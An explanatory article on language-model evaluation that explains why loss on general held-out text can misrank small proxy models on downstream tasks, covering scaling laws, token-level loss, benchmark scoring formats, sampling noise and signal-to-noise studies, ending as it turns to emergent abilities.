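# Why loss on general text can mislead about the task performance of small language models

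## Language-model loss, task accuracy and the use of small models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, which means running a very large body of text through the network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each next piece of text. A large run costs too much to repeat, so developers use small models to settle most choices about it beforehand, such as which web pages to include and how big a step the training algorithm should take. They usually compare the small models by their loss on general text that the models did not see in training. Users care whether the finished model gets the maths problem or the medical question right, and a lower loss does not guarantee that. Developers often can't compare the small models on the tasks themselves either, because the models do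 too badly to be told apart.

### Loss on held-out text

A model reads text as tokens, pieces of about a word or less, which a separate program called a tokenizer cuts. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a text continues with "iron" and the model had given "iron" a probability of 0.2. The loss at that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.001 it would be 6.9. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all T tokens of a text:

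loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Training reduces the loss on the training text, but a model can achieve part of this reduction by memorising the text. Developers therefore measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. The general-corpus loss is the loss on held-out text of the kind used in pretraining. For example, *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, Reddit, code, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

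Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Perplexity and loss always rank models the same way.

Neither number is comparable between models with different tokenizers, since a longer token is harder to predict but covers more text. Bits per byte removes the difference by spreading the loss over the bytes of the original text:

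bits per byte = (loss in nats per token) ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

The tokenizer that Wang, Luo and colleagues used for their ordinary models averages 4.56 bytes per token. With that tokenizer, a loss of 3.0 nats per token is 3.0 ÷ 0.693 = 4.33 bits per token, or 4.33 ÷ 4.56 = 0.95 bits per byte. Converting to bits per byte can reverse the ranking of two models. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. A model with the smaller vocabulary and a loss of 2.0 nats per token would look much better than one with the larger vocabulary and a loss of 2.8. Their losses in bits per byte would be 1.20 and 1.09, so the second model is the better predictor.

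Parameter Golf was a 2026 contest in which participants had to minimise held-out loss on a fixed set of web text with a 16-megabyte model and ten minutes of training, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Over six weeks the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. One technique improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Participants scored the text through a sliding window, which gave each token more preceding text. Losses are comparable only if the evaluator gives every model the same amount of context.

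### The scaling law

Loss is attractive for small-scale work because it falls smoothly as models grow. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, gave the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the amount that the model's finite size adds to the loss, and B/D^b is the amount that training on finite data adds. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to many finished training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so they can also use the fitted formula to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

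Wang, Luo and colleagues recently fitted this formula to loss in bits per byte, replacing N with training operations per token and D with bytes of text. For an ordinary tokenized model, they found E = 0.859, A = 2,410.6, a = 0.461, B = 10,460 and b = 0.489. A model of about 200 million parameters needs some 1.2 billion operations per token. With 45.6 billion bytes of text (10 billion tokens), its predicted loss is 0.859 + 0.156 + 0.064, or 1.08 bits per byte. Doubling the model's size would lower this by only about 0.04. About four fifths of the loss is E, which neither a larger model nor more data can reduce, so developers are comparing models by small differences in the rest.

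The constants do not carry over from one training set-up to another. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, fitted the same form and concluded that a model should be trained on about 192 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large ones widened. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attributed much of the difficulty of extrapolating to poor tuning. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

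### Proxy models and what developers ask of them

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went into the final training runs of released models. The rest included spending on scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

In a typical experiment, a developer tests a choice on a small model, called the proxy, before making it for a larger one, called the target. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine for the data teams at frontier companies. *αTransfer* (2026) mentions two well-known cases. In one, researchers carry learning rates (the step size of training) from small models to large ones. In the other, a proxy with 280 million parameters was used to choose the mixture of training data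 for a model with 8 billion. Lourie and colleagues used small models to study an architectural choice, where to place a transformer's normalization layers.

A small proxy model can mislead even when loss is the only measure of interest. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public web corpus, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM gave better loss and better average accuracy over five benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but worse results at a slightly higher one. They then trained the proxies with a far smaller learning rate than usual. This brought the proxies' ranking of 23 candidate datasets by loss close to the ranking by loss from individually tuned models with a billion parameters (a rank correlation above 0.95). The method helps developers predict which corpus will give the lowest loss at scale, but the result does not show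 whether that corpus will also give the best task performance.

How accurate a measure must be depends on its use. A laboratory that wants to forecast a target model's accuracy on a benchmark before training it needs a calibrated number. The common method is two-step prediction, which predicts a loss from model and data size, then an accuracy from that loss. Ranking training choices is less demanding because the developer needs only their order. If a measure is wrong by the same amount for two corpora, it still ranks them correctly. Researchers who study ranking often report decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that the small proxy models put in the same order as the target models.

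The case for using general-corpus loss is weakest when ranking unrelated models, which different organisations trained on different data, often with different tokenizers. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. This is a good reason to trust loss when choosing a learning rate or an architecture, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between corpora, where the pretraining data changes. Lourie and colleagues expect research on data to need other techniques.

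### How benchmarks score a model

There are two main ways to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates them with a school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the four options as A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model gives the highest probability as the next token. In full-answer scoring, also called cloze or completion scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator appends each answer separately, first "basalt", then "iron", and so on, and counts the one with the highest probability as the model's choice. The options never appear together, so an option like "none of the above" makes no sense in this format.

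Full-answer scoring also needs a correction for length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probability 0.3 each scores 0.027, which is lower than a one-token answer with probability 0.1. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which reverses the ranking, since the longer answer then scores −1.20 and the shorter one −2.30. Other evaluators divide by the number of characters. Still others subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, so that "whirlpool bath" does not score below "bathtub" merely because it is a rarer phrase.

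The answer format can change a model's score by more than the differences between models that a developer is trying to detect. Gu and colleagues cite scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, of 78.6% with option letters and 60.2% with full answers. Weak models tend to score higher with full answers. Using full-answer scoring, Gu and colleagues report 33.6% for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. Hu and colleagues, who did not use full-answer scoring for that test, report 24.3%, which is chance level, though the two set-ups also differ in other details. To deal with the problem, both teams report whichever format gives a model its higher score.

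Other benchmarks require the model to write its answer. For a maths problem, a program compares the final result with the correct answer supplied with the question. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against tests. Guessing almost never succeeds on these benchmarks, so weak models score near zero. In Hu and colleagues' table, TinyLlama solves 2.3% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 0.7% of the harder MATH set. Generated answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports steadier coding scores from generating more programs per problem when estimating pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests.

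### The MiniCPM case

The MiniCPM project had problems with both kinds of measure. In 2024 Hu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, searched for good training settings for two models of 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters by experimenting on much smaller ones. They called these tests "wind tunnel experiments" and judged the results by loss on C4, an open corpus of web text.

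To set the batch size (the amount of text per training step), the team trained models of 9, 30 and 170 million parameters at six batch sizes each. From the results they derived a rule: batch size in tokens = 1.21 × 10^9 ÷ L^6.24, where L is the loss on C4. At a loss of 2.5 this gives about 4 million tokens, and the team used 3.93 million for its 2024 models. The best learning rate stayed near 0.01 for models from 40 to 500 million parameters, and a check at 2.1 billion parameters gave the same result.

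The 2.4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3 on the team's benchmarks, against 49.0 for Mistral-7B, which is about three times as large. But the smaller model's data and training schedule also contributed to its score, and a good final model does not prove that a different measure would have picked worse settings.

The team changed the measure for the next generation. *MiniCPM4* (2025) states that the team had assumed in the first project that a lower loss meant a better model, and that loss on open pretraining datasets "cannot accurately reflect model performance on downstream tasks". Testing the small models directly on those tasks did not solve the problem, because the team found that most wind tunnel models have so few parameters and so little training data that they often do no better than guessing. The team instead used ScalingBench, a loss on worked solutions and answers to benchmark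 questions.

The team gave its criticism of corpus loss as the reason for the switch, but did not include an experiment showing how far the old measure had misled anyone. The 2024 searches were for batch size and learning rate, the kind of choice for which there is most reason to trust loss. The complaint about guessing has broader support. The Olmo 3 team, whose largest small-scale experiments used a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, describes chance-level scores on maths, code and multiple-choice questions as a known property of models trained with little compute. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) omits from its main results table any multiple-choice benchmark on which no billion-parameter model scores at least five points above chance.

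## What an average over general text leaves out

The MiniCPM team stopped using corpus loss because it did not reflect performance on tasks, but they did not explain the mismatch. One reason is that general-corpus loss is an average over tokens, so the most common kinds of token dominate it, whether or not a task depends on them.

### Loss as a weighted sum

Suppose that a developer sorts the T tokens of a held-out text into kinds, such as names, punctuation and the digits in calculations. If T_k tokens are of kind k and the model's average loss on them is L_k, the loss on the whole text is

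L = Σ w_k × L_k, where w_k = T_k / T

The weight w_k of each kind of token k is its share of the text. A developer who wants a model for arithmetic would put a large weight on the digits in calculations, but loss on general text weights them only by how often they appear.

Take two invented models and a task that depends on 1% of the tokens.

| | Loss on other tokens (99%) | Loss on task tokens (1%) | Overall loss |
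|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.495 |
| Model B | 2.52 | 1.00 | 2.505 |

Model A has the lower overall loss by about 0.01 nats. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) converts differences in average loss into probability ratios. Raising e to the difference between two models' losses gives the ratio of the geometric mean probabilities they assign to the correct tokens. By this measure, Model B gives the task tokens e^1.00, or about 2.7, times the probability that A does (0.37 against 0.14), while A gives all other tokens 2% more probability than B does. The overall ranking also depends on the share of task tokens in the text, and B would have the lower loss if that share were above 1.96%.

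A gap of 0.01 nats is also hard to detect in small models. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports a perplexity of 41.7 for a model with 79 million parameters, with a standard deviation of 2.25 over three runs that differed only in their random seed. That standard deviation corresponds to about 0.05 nats of loss, five times the gap between A and B.

### Real models with uneven losses

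The invented numbers are extreme, but researchers have measured similar patterns. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with designs that replace attention, the operation that relates each token directly to earlier ones. They trained both kinds of model on the Pile, a public collection of text, and looked separately at tokens that a model can predict by recalling text from earlier in the same passage. For instance, if a text has already mentioned "Tim Rice", a second "Tim" makes "Rice" likely. To find such tokens automatically, they picked the second token of any pair that had already appeared in the passage but was rare in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text.

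At about 350 million parameters, a transformer and an RWKV model had overall perplexities of 9.44 and 9.79, a gap of less than 0.04 nats in loss. On recall tokens their perplexities were 1.98 and 3.82, so the transformer gave the correct tokens about 1.9 times the probability that RWKV did. RWKV was slightly better on the rest of the text. In another comparison, a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had an overall loss of 2.27, against 2.56 for a transformer with 73 million, but its perplexity on recall tokens was 3.43, against the transformer's 2.41. The Hyena model's lower overall loss isn't surprising, since it was larger and had trained on five times as much text, but neither advantage made up for its weakness at recall.

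Reversals also occur between models of the same size, though they may disappear in larger models. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* compares a default model with a variant named SoftPrior. In all three pairs of runs at 79 million parameters, the variant had worse overall perplexity but better perplexity on distant identifiers (35.4 against 49.9 on average). At 318 million parameters, the two measures ranked the models the same way in every pair. A developer who chose by overall loss at the smaller size would have rejected the variant, which on average had better overall perplexity at the larger size.

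These experiments compare one loss with another. In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared perplexity with task scores. They measured the perplexity of nine models on long government reports and compared it with the models' scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs. The correlation was −0.18. If perplexity were a good predictor of the scores, the correlation would be near −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

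The probability of a token might be a poor guide to ability, or the average might contain the wrong tokens. To find out which, Fang and colleagues measured perplexity on only some of the tokens. They had a strong model predict each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. They kept tokens whose log-probability rose sharply with the full text, unless those tokens were still hard to predict. Fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on the long context. Perplexity on the selected tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores, and of −0.86 and −0.84 with scores on two other long-input benchmarks.

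This is good evidence for the second explanation, at least for long inputs, although there were only nine models and they came from different organisations. The method also needs a capable model to pick the tokens. When each model picked its own, the measure no longer distinguished between the models. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) reports a similar result for benchmarks more generally, with perplexities on selected single tokens predicting scores better than averages over passages or documents. But with so many tokens to choose from, some will fit a set of scores by chance.

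### When the losses fall together

The weights do not affect which model ranks higher if one model has a lower loss on every component. If model B in the table above had losses of 2.45 and 1.90, it would have a lower loss than A on both kinds of token, and so on any mixture of them. More generally, if all the L_k fall as a single quantity rises, such as the amount of training, then every choice of positive weights ranks the models in the same order. The weighted-sum argument shows that general-corpus loss can mislead, but whether it does depends on how much the models differ in what they are good at.

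Li and Merrill compared two 7-billion-parameter models with closely matched data and training, one a transformer and the other a hybrid that also has recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs and by 0.024 on function words such as prepositions, but almost the same as the transformer's on long repeated phrases. The hybrid would therefore do better on most tasks, as it does on overall loss. However, the transformer did better in an artificial test of closing brackets, so it could still do better on a task made up of such predictions.

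Models that learn from the same data also tend to learn in a similar order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text during training. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. They described it with an S-shaped curve:

token loss at step t ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

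Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, τ is the step at the middle of the drop, and λ sets how abrupt the drop is. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Overall loss falls smoothly only because the losses on different tokens drop at different times. With such a sequence of drops, a model with lower overall loss is usually further along and is seldom worse on any large group of tokens. But overall loss can keep improving for a long time while the losses on the tokens that a task needs have not begun to drop, or have already finished dropping. We can then infer little about task performance from a difference in overall loss, even though the difference does not favor the wrong model.

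### Predicting one loss from another

If losses on different texts fall together, it should be possible to calculate one from another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, worked out how. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six corpora, from web pages to pure code, and found that a shifted power law connects the losses. For a single model, tested on text unlike its training data, the relation is

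L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test|train

L_train is the model's loss on text like its training data, and E_train is the floor E in the scaling law for that text. The bracket is therefore the part of the loss that further scaling could still remove. E_test|train is the corresponding floor on the test text for a model trained only on the original corpus. K and κ are constants fitted to the results.

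The exponent κ determines how much the test loss falls as the model improves on the training text. At κ = 1 the two losses fall in proportion. If K = 1 and κ = 2, reducing the bracket from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the test loss by 0.19, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.03. With κ = 0.5 the same two steps lower it by 0.05 and 0.13, so the later step helps more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw diminishing gains, as in the κ = 2 example, when they tested models on code after training them on web text that contained little code. As the models got better at predicting English, their loss on code improved less and less. For multiple-choice tasks, which they scored by the loss on the correct answer, κ was usually below 1.

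They also related the losses of pairs of models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data from different corpora. One version of the formula links the two models' losses on their own corpora, and another links their losses on the same test. These relations save computation. When only eight small models trained on a code corpus were used, an ordinary scaling law explained 45% of the variation in loss across the full set of 88, while translating a law already fitted to another corpus explained 98.6%.

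Predictions for tasks were less reliable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues forecast the loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on a new corpus, using small-scale results on that corpus and a large model trained on educational web pages. When they predicted from the large model's loss on the same task, the average error was 1.2% for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely next sentence, but 17.6% for the easier ARC science questions. The floors are hard to estimate, and the researchers suspect that bad estimates cause many of the failures. They also tested only multiple-choice tasks and one set of training settings.

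Loss is a safer guide among models with the same training corpus because, under the formula, they lie on one rising curve. A different corpus can have a different K, κ and floor, so a model trained on it can have a lower loss on general text but lie on a worse curve for the task. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that training data moves these curves far more than architecture, tokenizer or model size does.

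### The choice of validation text

Comparing corpora is also difficult because a developer has to choose the text on which to measure the loss. A model has an advantage on text like its training data, where it has learned the usual topics, vocabulary and layout. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report losses for models of one design (Mamba, 421 million parameters) after about 8 billion tokens of training on three different corpora. These include FineWeb-Edu, which consists of web pages filtered for educational value, and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material.

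| Training corpus | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average over five validation texts | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |

Each model has the lowest loss on text from its own corpus, so the ranking depends on the choice of validation text. Averaging the loss over five texts does not solve the problem. The Pile model has the lowest average and the FineWeb-Edu model the highest, yet the FineWeb-Edu model has by far the lowest loss on correct answers to the benchmark questions.

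The task average also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Much of FineWeb-Edu's lead comes from MMLU, where its model has a loss of 2.14, compared with 4.51 for the Pile and 5.04 for C4. The C4 model is best on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A developer therefore has to decide which tasks matter before choosing the best corpus.

Changing the validation text can even reverse which models appear to gain accuracy sooner as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined models that another team had trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a broader open corpus. It plotted their accuracy on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, against validation perplexity. The RedPajama models seemed to gain accuracy sooner as perplexity fell on C4, but the C4 models seemed to gain it sooner as perplexity fell on text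 in 100 programming languages. Both plots used the same models and accuracies. The reversal is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, which lowers its models' perplexity on programming languages without making them better at conversation.

This bias can affect which training data is chosen when the choice is automated. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), most automated methods adjust the proportions of different sources to reduce a validation loss. If the validation text covers too few kinds of use, the method will optimize the mixture for the wrong purpose. Developers can instead pick validation text that resembles their tasks, but they must then know the tasks in advance.

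### A test with token-level losses

If averaging discards useful information, a forecast that uses the separate token losses should beat one that uses only their mean. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the accuracy of language models on 66 tasks. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far in a training run, the amount of computation between measurements, and the probabilities that the current model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of web text. NeuNeu learned from 144 public training runs, which covered 24 corpora and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

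The researchers compared it with logistic scaling laws, a common choice for the second stage of two-step prediction. For each task, such a law fits an S-shaped curve from average validation loss L to accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0))) + b

The constants a, k, L0 and b set the curve's height, steepness, midpoint and starting level. In the test, NeuNeu was given the first 20% of a run and forecast the rest. The logistic laws were given the true later losses, which a developer would have to predict. Even so, NeuNeu's average error was 44% lower, at 1.99 percentage points compared with 3.56 for the logistic laws. It also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7%.

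Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a version of the network on only past accuracies and computation, and it achieved roughly 90% of this reduction in error. Token-level losses supplied the remaining 10%, or about 0.16 percentage points. They cut the error on HellaSwag from 0.92 to 0.51 points, but on MMLU only from 2.11 to 2.02.

Another version received average token probabilities instead of individual ones. It did no better than the version without loss information, and did worse on eight of the ten main benchmarks. Hu, Pan and colleagues conclude that averaging discards useful information. The comparison is not quite fair to averages, however, because this version also pooled the averages from all earlier checkpoints into a single input, so the network could not separate a model's current average from its past ones.

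The 10% figure measures what token losses add when a record of the model's accuracies is already available. It may understate their value for small proxy models, whose accuracies often stay near chance and give little to extrapolate from. Hu, Pan and colleagues did not test token losses without accuracies, which would have been closer to that situation.

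## Why small models score near chance

Small models often score near chance when tested directly on tasks, as the MiniCPM paper reports. Some of these models have learned nothing about the task, while others have learned something that their accuracy doesn't show because of the scoring rule, the answer format or the small number of questions.

### Exact-match scoring

Suppose a model gets credit only for writing a gold answer of T tokens exactly, and gives each token probability p once it has written the earlier ones correctly. The chance that it writes the whole answer correctly is the product of the T probabilities, p^T. For an answer of 40 tokens:

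| Probability per token | Mean loss (nats) | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.5% | 19 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 30% | 390 |

The last column uses the number of questions in GSM8K's test set. The first model would probably score zero on a test of that size. From the first row to the second, loss falls by 0.12 nats and accuracy rises by 1.5 points. From the second to the third, loss falls by only 0.07 nats, but accuracy rises by 28 points.

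Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier tokens. Using the same p throughout is a simplification, because it treats the tokens as independent trials of equal difficulty. Real questions differ in difficulty, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 nats per token on half the questions and 0.20 on the other half. Its mean loss is 0.105, as in the second row, but it would answer 67% of the easy half correctly and almost none of the hard half, so its accuracy would be 34% instead of the 1.5% that a single p gives.

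The formula also assumes that only one text is acceptable. A model can reach the correct answer to a maths problem in many ways, so the probability of any one worked solution is only a lower bound on the chance of success.

### Multiple-choice scoring

A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so its probability may not be a product over many tokens. But the answer is scored only on whether the correct option ranks first. Suppose the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.30. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.29, the loss on that option falls from 2.30 to 1.24 nats, but the answer is still marked wrong. It is marked right if the probability rises to 0.31.

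Accuracy over many questions can rise gradually, but only when the model's knowledge is strong enough to change which option it ranks first. In a weak model, the ranking may depend on other things, such as how common the words in each option are. If these are unrelated to which option is correct, accuracy stays at chance. The loss on the correct option is not a complete substitute for accuracy, because wrong options can gain probability at the same time.

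Lucky guesses also make differences in knowledge look smaller. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

A model that knows 2% of the answers would score 26.5% on average, just 1.5 points more than one that knows nothing.

### Option letters and full answers

To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is correct, find the letter next to it in the prompt and give that letter as the next token. Ordinary text gives it little practice at this. Gu and colleagues tested 15 models with both option-letter and full-answer scoring. Some of their results, in percent, were:

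| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, full answers | MMLU, letters | MMLU, full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.4 | 68.3 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 51.1 |

On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, OLMo-1B scored at chance with letters and 43 points higher with full answers, so its letter score didn't reflect what it had learned about science. Gu and colleagues point out that a weak model may be strongly biased toward one letter, such as B. Since the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, that model scores about 25% regardless of what it has learned.

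Whether a model can use the letters depends on more than its size. Falcon-7B was at chance on ARC-Easy in this format, while StableLM2-1.6B, with less than a quarter of the parameters, scored almost 70%. The amount of training matters too. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores during training. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its full-answer scores, which levelled off. The Olmo 3 team's largest small-scale experiments used only 100 billion tokens, so full-answer scoring is probably better for proxies of that kind.

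Full-answer scoring is less suitable for strong models. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters, but only 69.0% with full answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, follows Gu and colleagues in using the higher of the two scores. This rule can exaggerate progress when a model learns to use the letters. The MMLU score under the rule rose from 40.5% for OLMo-7B to 54.4% for the later OLMo-7B-0424, but with full answers alone it rose only to 42.4%. Some of the remaining gain may be knowledge that full-answer scoring misses, but much of it is probably the ability to use the format. A developer checking whether a proxy predicts a target should therefore also compare them in the same format.

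### Sampling error

A benchmark is a finite sample of questions, so luck affects the score. Let p be the share of questions a model would answer correctly in an unlimited supply of similar ones. Each question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). If the n questions are independent, the variance of the average score is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

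standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions. At an accuracy of 25%, the standard error is √(0.1875/1,172) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model that guesses will usually score between 22.5% and 27.5%. A model that knows 2% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 26.5%, which is inside that range.

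The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If each score near chance has a standard error of 1.3 points and the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.3, or 1.8 points. A developer would need about 15,000 questions for a one-point gap to equal two standard errors. Models tested on the same questions often get the same ones right, which somewhat reduces the standard error of the difference.

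Small changes to the prompt add further variation. When Gu and colleagues slightly reworded their prompt and replaced three of its five worked examples, Pythia-1B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, fell from 40.4% to 37.6%. The standard error was 2.2 points, so much of the drop could be chance. But a change of that size could still reverse the order of two proxies if the evaluator used a different prompt for each.

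### Variation between runs and checkpoints

More questions do not remove the noise from training. Two models trained with the same settings but different random seeds get different scores on the same questions. One model's score also varies between checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. To measure this noise, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed in their initial parameters and ten in the order of their training data. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints.

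Benchmarks with a lot of variation between seeds also had a lot of variation between the last checkpoints of a run (R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order). This saves money, because a developer can estimate the noise from a single run instead of training ten models. Heineman and colleagues define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, over models trained on different corpora

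noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores ÷ its mean score

*Signal and Noise* divides a benchmark's signal, the spread in scores between training corpora, by its noise, the fluctuation in scores between checkpoints. The ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, which measures how well models of 60 to 750 million parameters predicted the ranking of 25 corpora at a billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well by itself. A benchmark with little noise still can't rank corpora that all get the same score, and a large gap between corpora is unreliable if scores fluctuate just as much between checkpoints.

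They also replaced each benchmark's usual score with the loss on its gold answers, measured in bits per byte. The signal-to-noise ratios in the table are for models with a billion parameters. The decision accuracies are for using models with 150 million parameters to predict the order at a billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, loss | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, loss |
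|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Choosing a corpus by the small models' scores on GSM8K or MATH was about as good as choosing at random. GSM8K had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2, so the gap between the best and worst of the 25 corpora was hardly larger than the usual fluctuation between checkpoints. Yet the same models ordered 93% of pairs of corpora correctly on ARC-Easy and 89% on MMLU. A low score can still be useful for ranking if it is consistently a little above chance.

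The improvement from using loss may not extend to predicting how many problems the large models solve, because Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and large models. The 90% for MATH therefore means that the ranking by loss on the gold answers at 150 million parameters predicted the ranking by the same loss at a billion. Using loss also slightly lowered decision accuracy on PIQA, from 73.3% to 72.7%.

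A larger test can be worse for comparing models. Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios. This smaller test had a higher overall ratio than the full one, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Errors in the questions may be part of the reason. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

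When accuracy is low and the test is small, it can be hard to tell whether a model is getting better or worse. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, as models trained on more text. Larger models improved steadily, but the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model fluctuated and trended downward, even though its loss on the written solutions kept improving.

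### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The scores of small models were also central to a debate about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. If so, small models would be useless as proxies for larger ones on these tasks.

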